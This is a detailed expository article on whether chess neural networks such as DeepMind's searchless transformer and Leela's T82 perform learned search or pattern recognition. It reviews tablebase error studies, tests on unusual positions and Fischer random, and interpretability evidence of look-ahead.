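Sorting failures by both length and familiarity would be a good first step in testing whether the network recognises patterns or has learned to search. Back-rank mates, in which a king can't escape from behind its own pieces, appear in 209,848 Lichess puzzles, while the Balestra mate, which uses a bishop and a queen, appears in 1,368. A network that relies on patterns should do better on a common mate in four than on a rare mate in two. Learned search should produce the opposite result, because two moves are easier to calculate than four, however unusual the final position is. The network could show both tendencies if it uses patterns to decide which lines to follow.

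A second test would compare puzzles of the same length that give the opponent different numbers of replies. Two puzzles might each take three moves, but one leaves the opponent a single legal reply each time while the other leaves ten. If the network compares lines internally, it has to cover more of them in the second puzzle, and its errors should increase with the number of plausible replies. If it recognises the final pattern directly, extra replies should matter less among puzzles of equal length and familiarity. Since many legal moves are irrelevant, an engine with explicit search could count only the replies that need separate answers.

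Matched pairs of positions would test whether the network responds to the detail that decides a tactical line. Each pair would contain a working combination and a near copy in which one changed piece makes the combination fail. The refutation would come at the second half-move in some pairs and at the eighth in others. A network with a limited search should handle both positions correctly when the refutation comes early enough, and begin to treat them alike when it comes later. If the network relies on pattern recognition, its success should depend more on how often similar refutations occurred in training. The altered position would have to remain plausible, or the network might react only to something it had never seen.

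An experimenter could give the network White's side after Bxh3 and see whether it plays g4. If it does, then it failed to avoid a trap that it can exploit one half-move later. Many Lichess puzzles arise from an opponent's blunder in a real game, so an experimenter could repeat this comparison on a large scale by testing whether the network exploits each blunder, then going back one half-move to see whether it would have made the blunder itself. A network that looks even one half-move ahead should avoid most of the mistakes it can punish.

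DeepMind has released the model's weights and code, so other researchers could run all these tests on the network that lost the bishop. But a network that relied only on stored patterns would still pass them if those patterns included every refutation. Jenner's group therefore used puzzles for a different purpose, choosing positions in which to look for representations of future moves inside Leela's network.

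## Endgames and won positions

A puzzle score counts a move as wrong if it differs from the published solution, even if it also wins. Endgames with few pieces can be scored more fairly because computers have solved them completely. Researchers at the University of Alberta (2024) point out that perfect play is unknown in openings and middlegames, but databases contain it for some endgames.

### What a tablebase contains

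An endgame tablebase lists the result of perfect play from every legal position with a given set of pieces. The program that builds it starts from the checkmates and works backwards. A position is a win if at least one move leads to a loss for the opponent, and a loss if every move leads to a win for the opponent. The remaining positions are draws. Public tablebases cover all endgames with up to seven pieces, including the kings.

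Many tablebases also give the distance to mate, which is the number of half-moves until checkmate if the winner takes the shortest route and the loser holds out as long as possible. A researcher can therefore check an engine's move without relying on another engine's evaluation.

### Leela's mistakes with three to five pieces

In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) tested two of Leela's older, convolutional networks in this way. The strong one was the best network its training run had produced by May 2021. The weak one came from the same run, after only 60 updates from random play. For each position, the network alone chose the move with the highest policy probability, and the full engine chose a move after a search.

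They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. A slow win was fine. They left out positions where every legal move leads to the same result. For the strong network, the counts are:

| Ending | Positions | Mistakes, network alone | 400 simulations | 1,600 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against bare king | 20,743 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rook against bare king | 24,692 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
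| Pawn against bare king | 8,596 | 5 (0.06%) | 0 | 0 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 (0.01%) | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 (0.14%) | 13 | 4 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 (0.15%) | 36 | 6 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 (0.24%) | 196 | 26 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 (0.25%) | 46 | 1 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 (0.44%) | 423 | 52 |

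Without search, the strong network made mistakes in 0.23% of all four-piece endgame positions. A search of 400 simulations removed 98.5% of these mistakes. Training reduced mistakes by a similar proportion. The weak network made mistakes in 10% of the same positions without search. With 1,600 simulations it still erred in 0.39%, more often than the strong network did without search.

These low error rates are less impressive than they look. A barely trained network already gets 90% right, partly because many positions have several moves that keep the result. The test also gives every position equal weight, although some occur far more often than others in real games.

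Haque (2021), in a thesis also called *On the Road to Perfection?*, added a five-piece ending, in which a queen and rook play against a queen. In a sample of about 830,000 positions, the strong network alone made mistakes in 1.86%, and 1,600 simulations reduced this to 0.03%. If a player had to make 30 decisions with an error rate of 1.86%, the chance of at least one mistake would be

1 − 0.9814^30 ≈ 43%.

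The error rate rose about 25-fold from three pieces to four and another eightfold from four to five. The second increase may be due more to the choice of five-piece ending than to the extra piece, since Haque chose that ending partly because it contains positions that are difficult for humans.

### Rare positions and deep ones

Haque and colleagues also sorted the mistakes by "decision depth". In a won position, this is the distance to mate. In a drawn position, it is the longest distance to mate after any losing move.

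The network alone made more mistakes at depths that few positions have, even when the depth was small and the win short. With 400 simulations, the engine made mistakes only at larger depths, and the number of positions at each depth no longer mattered.

This comes close to testing whether the network's success depends on the length of a win or on its familiarity, which would help distinguish pattern recognition from learned search. The explicit search solved the short wins however rare they were, as a search should. If the network had learned an effective short search, it should have solved them too. Its failures in rare but shallow positions are therefore evidence for pattern recognition over learned search, at least in this network.

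The evidence is limited because Haque and colleagues counted how often each depth occurs in the tablebase, not in Leela's training games. They suggest counting depths in the training games as future work. Rare depths may also contain unusually tricky positions. Finally, the result concerns a convolutional network from 2021, while Jenner's group studied T82, a later transformer.

### Three endings that went wrong

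In one of Haque's examples, White has only a king on a7 and a queen on d3, and Black has only a king on c6 and a queen on h1. Black can win by checking from g1. The network gives that move a probability of 9.7%, but it gives a check from a1 10.7%. White answers the check from a1 by moving the queen to a6, which blocks it and checks Black's king. Black then has to exchange queens or lose its own, and the exchange leaves only the two kings after four half-moves, which is a draw.

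The network's value output correctly distinguishes the two checks once the network receives the resulting positions. On a scale from −1 to 1, it rates the position after the winning check at 0.35 and the position after the drawing check at 0.01. The search therefore switches to the winning move after a few simulations. The policy output missed a short refutation that the value output could detect one half-move later. Similarly, DeepMind's transformer changed its evaluation after its rook captured a knight.

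In the second example, White has a king on c4 and a pawn on c7, one step from becoming a queen. Black's king is on a5 and the rook gives check from b4. White wins by moving the king to d3 or d5. The network moves it to c3, which allows Black to save the game with a trick:

1. Black moves the rook to b6.
2. White promotes the pawn to a queen on c8.
3. Black gives check with the rook on c6.
4. White's queen takes the rook, and Black has no legal move. The game is a draw by stalemate.

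If White doesn't take the rook, the rook takes the queen. With the king on d3, the rook wouldn't give check from c6 and the trick would fail. The value network rates the position after the drawing move at 0.91, nearly a certain win, and the position after the move to d3 at 0.85. Search is slow to correct this because it averages the network's values over the lines it tries. The engine needs about 12,000 simulations to find a winning move.

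In the third example, White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. White wins by advancing the pawn two squares. Both pawns then become queens, and White's queen gives three checks in a row. The last check comes from a1, with Black's king between the two queens. The king has to move aside, and White takes Black's queen.

The final check is the 15th half-move of this line. Without search, the network chooses the winning pawn move, but only by 35.6% to 34.8% over a king move that draws. That margin is too narrow to suggest that the network looked ahead to the checks. With search, the engine chooses the drawing move at 400 to 1,600 simulations and settles on the winning move only after about 2,700.

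A correct move in a very deep position can be just as uninformative. Haque tested the longest win in the queen-and-rook ending, which takes 131 half-moves. The network found a winning move, but White was in check and two of the four legal moves won, so a random choice would have succeeded half the time.

### Later tablebase tests

In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) ran a similar experiment with a newer version of Leela, and added Stockfish and more five-piece endings. Without search, Leela made mistakes in 1.32% of won positions and 1.07% of drawn ones. The researchers set both engines to a rating of 2850, so these figures don't show that Leela's networks had become worse. At that setting, Leela failed in 173 won positions with a queen against a bare king, where the strong network of 2021 had made no mistakes.

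In won positions with a rook against a lone pawn, the reported figures imply that Leela's error rate is about 0.14% when White attacks the pawn and 1.6% when the pawn is safe. An immediate capture needs hardly any look-ahead and is also an easy pattern to learn, so either could explain the difference. With a queen and rook against a pawn, the two rates are much closer, at about 1.0% and 1.3%.

There appears to be no published tablebase test of DeepMind's transformer or of Leela's transformer networks. The evidence on how DeepMind's network handles won positions comes from its labels, its inputs and the games its developers describe.

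### Why a mate in three looks like a mate in five

When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it outputs the number of moves to mate instead of a centipawn score. Ruoss and colleagues convert every such output into a winning chance of 100%, so a mate in one gets the same label as a mate in twenty. Any score above about +1,316 centipawns falls in the same bin as these mates.

They show the consequence in a game between their smallest network, with 9 million parameters, and a human with a blitz rating of 2145. The network, playing White, could move its knight to h6 with check and force mate in three moves. It moved the knight to d6 instead, also with check, which forces mate in five. Training had given it no reason to prefer the faster mate:

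| Move | Forced mate | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Knight to h6 | 3 moves | 100% |
| Knight to d6 | 5 moves | 100% |

A network that had learned its labels perfectly would give both moves the same value. A real network's predictions differ slightly, and the program plays the move with the higher value, even if the gap is a hundredth of a percentage point and is unrelated to the length of the mate.

One slow choice does little harm. After the knight moves to d6 and the human replies, White can still force mate in at most four more moves. But the program then evaluates all the legal moves again, and the network has no record of which mate it was working toward. A move that mates in four and a move that starts a different mate in eight both have the label 100%, so the program can keep switching between winning plans without getting closer to checkmate.

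Ruoss and colleagues report that their program sometimes fails to take a virtually certain win, and might draw or even lose the game. Each extra move gives the network another chance to make a mistake. If it had a 1% chance of spoiling the win on each move, it would spoil about 26% of its wins over 30 extra moves.

A program can finish a won game without memory, although DeepMind's researchers partly attribute their network's difficulty to its lack of memory. A tablebase has no memory either, but it gives the distance to mate for each won position, so a program using it can always force checkmate by choosing moves that reduce that distance. DeepMind's labels contain no such distance. Leela's developers addressed this by training their networks to predict how many half-moves remain in the game, as an extra output alongside the policy and the value.

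The smoothed labels in the revised version of DeepMind's paper separate a forced mate from a large advantage. By the smoothing formula, a score of +1,400 puts about 57% of the label's weight in the top bin, while a forced mate puts about 82% there. But two forced mates still have identical labels, because both start from exactly 100%. Labels that fell slightly with each extra move to mate could fix this if the bins near 100% were narrow enough to show the difference.

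### Draws by repetition

A player can also turn a win into a draw by repeating positions, and DeepMind's network can't detect repetitions because its input doesn't include earlier positions. The input does include the move number and the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move. These numbers differ each time a position recurs, but they don't show that it has occurred before.

Ruoss and colleagues therefore had the playing program keep track of the game. Before each move, it checks whether any option would produce the same position for the third time. If so, it replaces the network's value for that move with 50%, the value of a draw. Suppose the network values its best move at 98% and the next best at 96%, but the best move would complete a repetition. The program lowers the 98% to 50% and plays the other move. In a lost position where every other move has a value below 20%,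 the same rule makes the program choose the draw.

The repetition test covers only the program's next move. A losing opponent can sometimes force a repetition by giving check over and over. A player has to see this danger several moves earlier to avoid it, and Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that their program can't plan ahead for it. Strictly speaking, the test is itself a tiny explicit search, since the program works out the position after each move, but it covers a single rule and doesn't help the network judge positions.

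### When Stockfish chooses the move

Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to address the network's indecisive play in won positions. If the network gives each of its five top-rated moves a winning chance above 99%, the program checks those moves with Stockfish. If Stockfish also puts all five above 99%, the program plays the one Stockfish rates highest. A winning chance of 99% corresponds to about +1,250 centipawns, an advantage of slightly more than a queen and a knight on Shannon's count.

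This rule leaves some won positions to the network. If only two moves force mate and the third best is worth 90%, the program doesn't use Stockfish, and the network may still play the slower mate. The game with the two knight checks must have been such a case or one played without the rule, since Stockfish is unlikely to have chosen a mate in five over a mate in three.

Ruoss and colleagues introduce both workarounds for games against humans and bots, so the Lichess ratings, including 2895, come from play that used them. They don't state whether the puzzle test or the internal tournament also did. When comparing the engines in the tournament, they mention that DeepMind's engines need a workaround for repetition, which suggests that at least this one was active there. Their overview of the published code lists scripts for the puzzles and the tournament but none for playing on Lichess, and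 it doesn't mention either workaround.

For the puzzles, the question hardly matters. Most have one clearly best move, so five moves above 99% should be rare. For the ratings, it could matter more. If the network scored 95% against humans with Stockfish's help and would have scored 90% without it, its rating would fall by

400 × [log₁₀(0.95/0.05) − log₁₀(0.90/0.10)] ≈ 130 points.

The real effect may be much smaller, because many humans resign before the network has to checkmate them. Ruoss and colleagues don't report how often Stockfish chose a move or how many games it saved.

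Goldberg is therefore right that the complete program didn't play all its Lichess games without search. In some won positions, it chose its moves with the help of Stockfish, one of the strongest search-based chess engines in the world. But the network reached those positions with no help from Stockfish beyond the training labels. The claim that the program plays without search holds for the moves that won the advantage, but the abstract leaves out a qualification needed for the rating as a whole.

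### Which failures bear on search

Choosing a slow mate is not evidence for or against learned search. Even if the network calculated both knight checks through to checkmate inside its layers, its training would still reward it for giving them the same value. But a network could also recognise an overwhelming attack and give both moves a high value without calculating either mate.

Repeating positions is also weak evidence that a network lacks internal search. Even a network with a perfect internal search couldn't avoid a third occurrence of a position if its input didn't show the first two. Leela's networks receive up to seven earlier positions, so their failure to detect a recent repetition would be more informative.

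Leela's stalemate blunder is different because the board shows every piece involved in the trick, and Leela's training distinguishes a draw from a win. The 2021 network missed a line of five half-moves even though its inputs and training targets contained the relevant information. The same goes for the exchange of queens. These mistakes are evidence against a reliable search, though they don't rule out a selective one that overlooked the saving move.

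A tablebase test would also make this distinction for DeepMind's network. The experimenter could give it millions of positions with four or five pieces, switch off both workarounds and count only the moves that change the result. A slow mate would then count as correct, and repetition would not matter because each position would be tested separately. For each mistake, the experimenter would have to check that Stockfish evaluates the ending correctly in 50 milliseconds, since otherwise the network may have learned a wrong label. Sorting the remaining mistakes by depth and by how often similar positions occur in ChessBench would supply the count that the study of Leela lacked.

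## Positions unlike the training games

A network that plays ordinary positions well may have memorised them, learned patterns that hold in normal games, or learned something that works in any legal position. Testing it on positions that rarely or never occur in normal games helps distinguish these explanations.

### How much the network could have memorised

DeepMind's largest network has 270 million parameters and learned from 15.3 billion labels, about 57 per parameter, so it can't have stored them one by one. Training used each label fewer than three times on average.

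Most positions in a new game are missing from the training data. Ruoss and colleagues built a test set from 1,000 Lichess games played a month after the training games, and found 14.7% of its positions in the training data, mostly from very early in the game. For the puzzles, the figure was 1.33%. Adding more games would not have raised this coverage quickly, because each extra game still brought about 53 new positions. One million games contain 55 million distinct positions, and ten million contain 530 million. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern for MAV, a later DeepMind transformer with 2.7 billion parameters. About 10% of the positions MAV played in the evaluation were in its training data, but virtually none of those between moves 20 and 50 were.

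These figures count only exact matches, so a position that differs from a training position by one irrelevant pawn move counts as new, even though a network could treat the two alike. The low overlap therefore rules out memorising whole positions as the source of most of the network's strength, but it doesn't rule out memorising parts of positions, such as a king trapped behind its own pawns.

A network that memorises its training examples does better on them than on new ones, which is called overfitting. In DeepMind's experiments, networks with 7 million parameters or more overfitted when trained on only 10,000 games. The overfitting disappeared with 100,000 games, and the three full-sized networks showed no sign of it.

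Ruoss and colleagues also tested whether training more on common positions helps. Their training data lists each position once, however many games reached it. For comparison, they trained a 9-million-parameter network on positions sampled as often as they occur in real games, so the starting position made up more than 1% of the samples. This network solved 49.9% of the puzzles, compared with 83.3% for one trained on positions sampled evenly. It also picked Stockfish's top move less often (48.2% compared with 63.0%).

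They suspect that even sampling works better because it shows the network more varied positions. That is plausible for a network that has to generalise, although a test on puzzles and evenly drawn positions could hardly have rewarded memorised openings. A set of a thousand games contains about 63 distinct positions per game, and a set of a million contains about 55, so repeats probably made up only about a fifth of the weighted draws. That loss of variety seems too small to explain a gap of 33 percentage points, and something else may have gone wrong in the training run that used weighted sampling.

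### Legal moves on strange boards

The program around DeepMind's main network gives it only legal moves to rate, so its games can't show whether it learned the rules. Its raw output suggests it didn't. When Ruoss and colleagues had it rate all 1,968 moves, its top-rated move was legal in 0.5% of ordinary test positions, because training had never given it a value for an illegal move. The behavioural-cloning variant, which was trained to predict Stockfish's best move, chose a legal move 99.5% of the time. Goldberg's objection that the network didn't learn the rules therefore holds for the main network but not for this variant.

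Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, applied this test to positions excluded from the training data. They trained their own 270-million-parameter network by behavioural cloning on ChessBench, after removing about 2.5 million positions that can arise only when a pawn has promoted, such as those where a player has three queens or both bishops on squares of the same colour. They also created an extreme set of positions in which White has two to four rooks and three to fifteen knights scattered over the board, and Black has only a king. The network is not restricted to legal moves.

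| Positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice | Whole puzzle solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 58.8% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | – |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 54.7% |
| More pieces than a normal set | 97.2% | 30.5% | – |
| Two bishops on one colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | – |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | – |
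| Scattered knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | – |

The column of legal moves is the best evidence that the network learned general rules. It had never seen a board with nine knights, yet it usually moved them correctly. In the puzzles with promoted pieces, it made only four illegal moves, each with a pinned piece, one that must stay where it is because it shields its king. It handled the other 338 pins correctly. A player can recognise a pin either by imagining the capture that would follow, a very short look-ahead, or by noticing three pieces in a line.

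General language models show a stronger dependence on familiar positions. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked several of them for moves in 500 well-known opening positions and 500 with randomly placed pieces. At its lowest reasoning setting, Google's Gemini 3 Flash proposed illegal moves in 0.2% of the openings and 51.6% of the random positions.

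The quality of the chess transformer's moves is harder to judge. The model scored only four percentage points lower on puzzles with promoted pieces, a difference of less than two standard errors for samples of 1,000 puzzles. The puzzles with promoted pieces also had slightly shorter solutions, which may hide part of a real drop in move quality.

The much larger fall in agreement with Stockfish on boards with extra pieces probably exaggerates the problem. A player with three queens usually has many winning moves, so it matters little whether the network picks Stockfish's first choice. ChessBench makes this worse because Ruoss and colleagues broke ties between equally valued moves arbitrarily, so when several moves forced mate, the network was trained on whichever one they picked. Counting how often the network's move turns a winning position into a draw or loss would measure its play on these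 boards more fairly.

Mészáros and colleagues' network is also much weaker than DeepMind's. It reached a Lichess rating of about 1550 in bullet, which is faster than blitz. It learned only the best moves and trained on some 2.6 billion examples, while DeepMind's largest network trained on 41 billion. A stronger network might adapt better to strange positions, or its strength might drop more in them.

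### Fischer random chess

In Fischer random chess, also known as Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in one of 960 arrangements, with Black's mirroring White's, so memorised openings are of almost no use. The king must start between the rooks, and the bishops on squares of opposite colours. The other rules are the same as in standard chess, except that castling is adapted to where the king and rooks start.

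Ruoss and colleagues entered their smallest network, with 9 million parameters, in Fischer random games against bots on Lichess. It reached a rating of 1539, compared with 2054 in normal chess, and they conclude that the change was too great for their models to handle. Lichess rates Fischer random separately, so the 515-point gap can't be read as the 5% expected score it would imply on a single scale. Castling may also account for some of the drop, since the network had only seen kings castle from their usual square.

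They did not test their largest network this way. Schultz and colleagues, whose team included Ruoss, later entered one of the 2024 networks in tournaments of both kinds. They describe it as the model that showed grandmaster-level performance, so it was probably the largest. Their own MAV had trained on Fischer random positions as well as normal ones:

| Player | Normal chess | Fischer random |
|---|---|---|
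| MAV with 2,000 simulations | 1707 | 1602 |
| Stockfish, level 15 | 1520 | 1436 |
| DeepMind's 2024 network | 1370 | 1208 |
| MAV without search | 1367 | 1278 |
| Stockfish, level 10 | 1225 | 1141 |

Each column rates a very basic search program at zero, so ratings can only be compared within a column. In normal chess, the 2024 network was 145 points above Stockfish's level 10 and 150 below level 15. In Fischer random, it was 67 above and 228 below, a loss of 78 points relative to each level. Relative to the other levels in the tournament, it lost more, up to 225 points.

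MAV also lost ground to Stockfish in Fischer random, despite having trained on it, so unfamiliar positions can't explain all of the 2024 network's loss. The two networks were practically level in normal chess, but MAV was 70 points ahead in Fischer random. That gap is a better estimate of how much the 2024 network lost by not training on Fischer random, though MAV is ten times the size of DeepMind's largest 2024 model and may generalise better for that reason. Either way, the loss is far smaller than the 515-point difference between the small network's Lichess ratings.

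Mészáros and colleagues found a loss between these two. Their network played 500 games of each kind against Stockfish at its five weakest levels, and its score fell from 61% in normal chess to 36% in Fischer random, a drop of about 240 rating points relative to the same opponents. Stockfish at full strength played the first ten moves for both sides, so many pieces had left their odd starting squares by the time the network took over. The network's difficulties therefore lasted into the middlegame.

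When the network did choose the first move in the 959 unfamiliar starting positions, it advanced the c-pawn or d-pawn two squares in 72% of cases, however the pieces behind them were arranged. Stockfish chose one of those two moves in 28%. The network's strong preference may do little harm, since many first moves are about equally good, but it is what one would expect from a network that learned its openings as patterns.

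On Lichess, the same network was rated 1571 in Fischer random, slightly above its 1550 in bullet. Mészáros and colleagues conclude that it plays the two almost equally well against Lichess players, and suggest that humans also depend on patterns and memorised openings. The ratings support this only weakly. Its opponents were human in 57% of its Fischer random games but only 14% of its bullet games. It also scored 30% in Fischer random against opponents with an average rating of 2041, which by the Elo formula implies a rating of about 1890, not 1571. A wide spread in the opponents' ratings could explain the mismatch, but in that case 100 games are too few to conclude much from.

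### What the loss of strength implies

Minimax search works the same way in Fischer random as in normal chess. Only the evaluation can suffer, if the formula or network behind it judges unfamiliar positions badly. In the tournament run by Schultz and colleagues, a search of 2,000 simulations raised MAV's rating almost as much in Fischer random (324 points) as in normal chess (340 points), though MAV's evaluations had the advantage of training on both.

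An engine with explicit search may still play worse in unusual positions. Pleiss and colleagues gave Leela two seconds per move, with search, on the same positions as the language models. Its moves lost an average of 4 centipawns in the well-known openings and 54 where the pieces had been placed at random. The random positions are also sharper, so a single mistake can lose more, and the comparison can't show whether Leela did worse because it evaluated them poorly or because they were harder.

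Playing strength fell in the tests when positions no longer fit familiar patterns. This would happen if the network plays by patterns, but it could also happen if the network has learned to search. A search inside the layers would have to generate moves, work out the resulting positions and evaluate them. Move generation seems to carry over well, judging by the legal moves on strange boards. Working out the next position can also carry over. MAV, which learned to write out the board after a move, did so correctly for 99.6% of randomly generated positions. Evaluation is more likely to fail, because the network learned it from ordinary games. The choice of which lines to follow is also more likely to fail, and a search within 16 layers would have to be very selective.

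The loss of strength in Fischer random is therefore evidence against a learned search as general as an explicit one, but not against a search that relies on learned judgement. A small loss would be just as ambiguous, because Fischer random games look more like normal ones as the pieces develop and the kings castle, and ordinary patterns start to apply again.

Horde, a variant that Mészáros and colleagues also tried, is even less informative about search. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. As Black, the network could use the general value of capturing pieces, but if it had learned to search for checkmate, it would be searching for the wrong thing. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde either, even though it searches. Against a version of Stockfish built for such variants, the network won 76 of its 500 games, 45 as Black and 31 as White.

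Short forced mates in Fischer random middlegames would make a cleaner test, because the rules alone decide whether a position is checkmate. A network that searches internally should still find most mates in two on unfamiliar boards, even if it misjudges quiet positions there, while one that relies on recognizing familiar mating attacks should do worse on both the mates and the quiet positions. The puzzles with promoted pieces are the closest to this test, and the network solved them nearly as often as ordinary puzzles. But a third queen moves like any other queen, and the rest of the board in those puzzles came from a normal game, so familiar patterns may have been enough.

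## Evidence of look-ahead inside Leela's network, and the objections to it

A network's moves rarely show how it chose them, so Jenner and colleagues examined the internal activations of T82, a Leela network that is about as strong without search as DeepMind's transformer. On difficult puzzles, these activations encode the move the player will make after the opponent's reply. Disrupting that information often stops the network from choosing the right current move.

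### Where the network stores a move

T82 keeps a list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares, and each of its 15 layers updates these lists. After the last layer, the network derives two vectors from each square's list, s for moves that start on the square and t for moves that end there. The score of a move from square i to square j is

z(i → j) = s_i · t_j,

and the scores of the legal moves become probabilities. Because a move's score depends only on its two squares, Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores future moves on the squares where they start or end.

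In one of their puzzles, Black's king is on h8, behind a pawn on h7. White moves a knight to g6 with check, and Black's only reply is to take it with the h-pawn. That opens the h-file, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4 with checkmate. The knight move is good only because of this rook move, the third half-move of the line. If the network looks ahead, the numbers it computes for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

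Before testing T82, the group trained it further until it behaved the same with and without a history of earlier positions. T82 normally receives the previous seven positions along with the current one, so anyone who alters a board would also have to invent a matching history. Changing the history usually made little difference, but in some positions it changed the output a lot, for unclear reasons. The modified network matched the original on puzzles and in games between the two, and some attention heads the group had already interpreted still seemed to serve the same function. Strictly speaking, the group's results describe only the modified network.

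### Puzzles that a small network fails

The group's first results on ordinary Lichess puzzles were noisy, and many of the effects were small. Jenner thinks that simple pattern matching could solve too many of the puzzles. To remove those, the group used Little Demon 2, a Leela network with 390,000 parameters, about 1/280 of T82's size. They started with 900,000 puzzles of at least three half-moves and kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

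- Little Demon 2 gave none of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%.
- T82 gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- Little Demon 2 gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that there was one clear line to look for.

About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained. Cruz, who reused the puzzles, reports stricter limits for Little Demon 2 (at most 5% for the first move and at least 70% for the reply), so the published thresholds may not be exactly those used.

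The selection favours sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures the piece that just moved there. Nearly all the effects below are stronger in these puzzles than in the others. The group left out puzzles that T82 gets wrong, because they wouldn't know which wrong line to look for. Later researchers did examine such failures.

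### Overwriting one square

Activation patching tests whether a network uses what it stores in a particular place. The experimenter runs the network on a puzzle, then on a slightly altered board where the solution no longer works. In a third run, on the original puzzle, the experimenter replaces one square's numbers at one layer with those from the altered board and lets the remaining layers run. If the correct move becomes much less likely, the network's choice depended on information stored at that square.

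The alteration has to spoil the solution in a way that simple rules would miss. For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred boards by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. It kept the boards that lowered T82's probability for the correct move to below 10% but hardly affected Little Demon 2, then chose the one that changed Little Demon 2's move probabilities the least. In the example, the alteration puts a piece on h6, which blocks the rook's line from h4 to the king, so there is no mate.

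Jenner and colleagues measured the damage as a fall in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. In the example, the most important square changes from layer to layer:

| Layers | Most important square | Its role |
|---|---|---|
| Early | h6 | The boards differ there |
| Middle | h4 | The rook will land there |
| Late | g6 | The knight lands there now |

The first and last rows follow from the network's design, since the two inputs differ only on h6 and the final score of the knight move depends on g6. The importance of h4 was surprising, and the same sequence holds on average across the dataset. At layer 10, overwriting the follow-up move's landing square lowers the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55, which would reduce it from 50%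 to 37%.

The altered board as a whole lowers the log odds by at least 2.2 in every puzzle, so some squares had to show a large effect. More notably, much of this effect passes through a square where nothing happens until the third half-move.

The square of the opponent's reply has no comparable effect, even in puzzles where it differs from the first move's square. That seems odd for a network that plays out lines. One explanation, which the group also considers, is that in minimax the opponent chooses the reply that is worst for the player, so removing that reply can't make the first move look worse. The replies in these puzzles are also mostly obvious.

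### Heads that pass information between squares

T82 has 360 attention heads, each with 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights for passing information between squares. When Jenner and colleagues patched the outputs of these heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its largest weight was the one carrying information from the follow-up's square to the first move's square (from h4 to g6 in the example). If the largest weight were chosen at random, this would happen in about 0.02% of puzzles.

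The group then ablated this one weight, setting it to zero and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to below 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together did much less damage. The group describes L12H12 as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to the present one. The order of the layers is consistent with this, since the follow-up's square matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the first move's square dominates after layer 12.

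But the large losses occur in only a minority of puzzles. When the reply lands on a different square from the first move, the single weight matters less than the other 4,095 together, so L12H12 may have a different function in those puzzles. Jenner told Filan that the effects are often large but almost absent in some puzzles. He thinks many of these exceptions can be explained individually, though he admits that this may not convince readers.

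Other heads seem to compute what the follow-up move would achieve. The group inspected attention patterns by hand and found 22 heads that mainly connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 that do so for bishop moves and 29 for rook moves. If the follow-up is a rook move to h4, the rook heads could pass on which squares a rook on h4 would attack, even though no rook is there yet.

To test this, the group blocked all information leaving the follow-up's square through the heads for the piece that would land there, except to the square where the piece starts, so that the network could still represent the move itself. They used only puzzles with more than three half-moves, where the follow-up has further consequences. In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds fell by at least 1.5, a much more widespread effect than that of the single weight in L12H12. Blocking the heads for other pieces or blocking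 a random square had little effect.

### Reading off the follow-up

A probe is a small model that learns to read a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. Jenner and colleagues modelled theirs on L12H12. The probe knows the square t₁ where the first move lands, and it scores each square y as a possible landing square for the follow-up:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t₁).

Here h_y is the list of 768 numbers for square y after a given layer, and U and V are learned 32 × 768 matrices. The probe then converts the scores into probabilities. A second probe of the same form predicts the square where the piece starts.

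The group trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% after layer 12. On a copy of T82 with random weights, the same kind of probe reached only 15%. The paper's abstract reports the 92% as accuracy for the whole move, but the detailed results report it for the landing square alone.

The comparison shows that the probe doesn't solve the puzzles by itself. This comparison is still a fairly easy test to pass, because any trained network might make h4 stand out, for example as a square from which a rook could attack the king. A probe on Little Demon 2, which fails these puzzles, would be a harder test.

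Jenner told Filan that he would distrust any claim about the network's mechanism that rested on the probe alone. Subtracting what the probe had found from the network's activations often made it play worse, but so did other changes to the same activations. The group has not shown that inserting a different future move makes the network change its present move to match. That would be much more direct evidence that the network uses the information the probe reads.

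### What Jenner's group claims

The first version of the paper calls these findings an "existence proof" of learned look-ahead, and the published version calls them "clear evidence". Both claims concern future moves along a single line of play. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that T82 looks ahead in every position or that they know the algorithm it uses. The network might identify a promising checkmate and prepare for it, or it might start from several possible moves and rate each by its best follow-up.

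In a post about the paper, Jenner describes how look-ahead could work without search. The network might follow one promising line and, if it fails, fall back on a move that is usually safe, though he strongly suspects that T82 sometimes compares lines. He notes that the look-ahead mechanisms are much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in normal positions.

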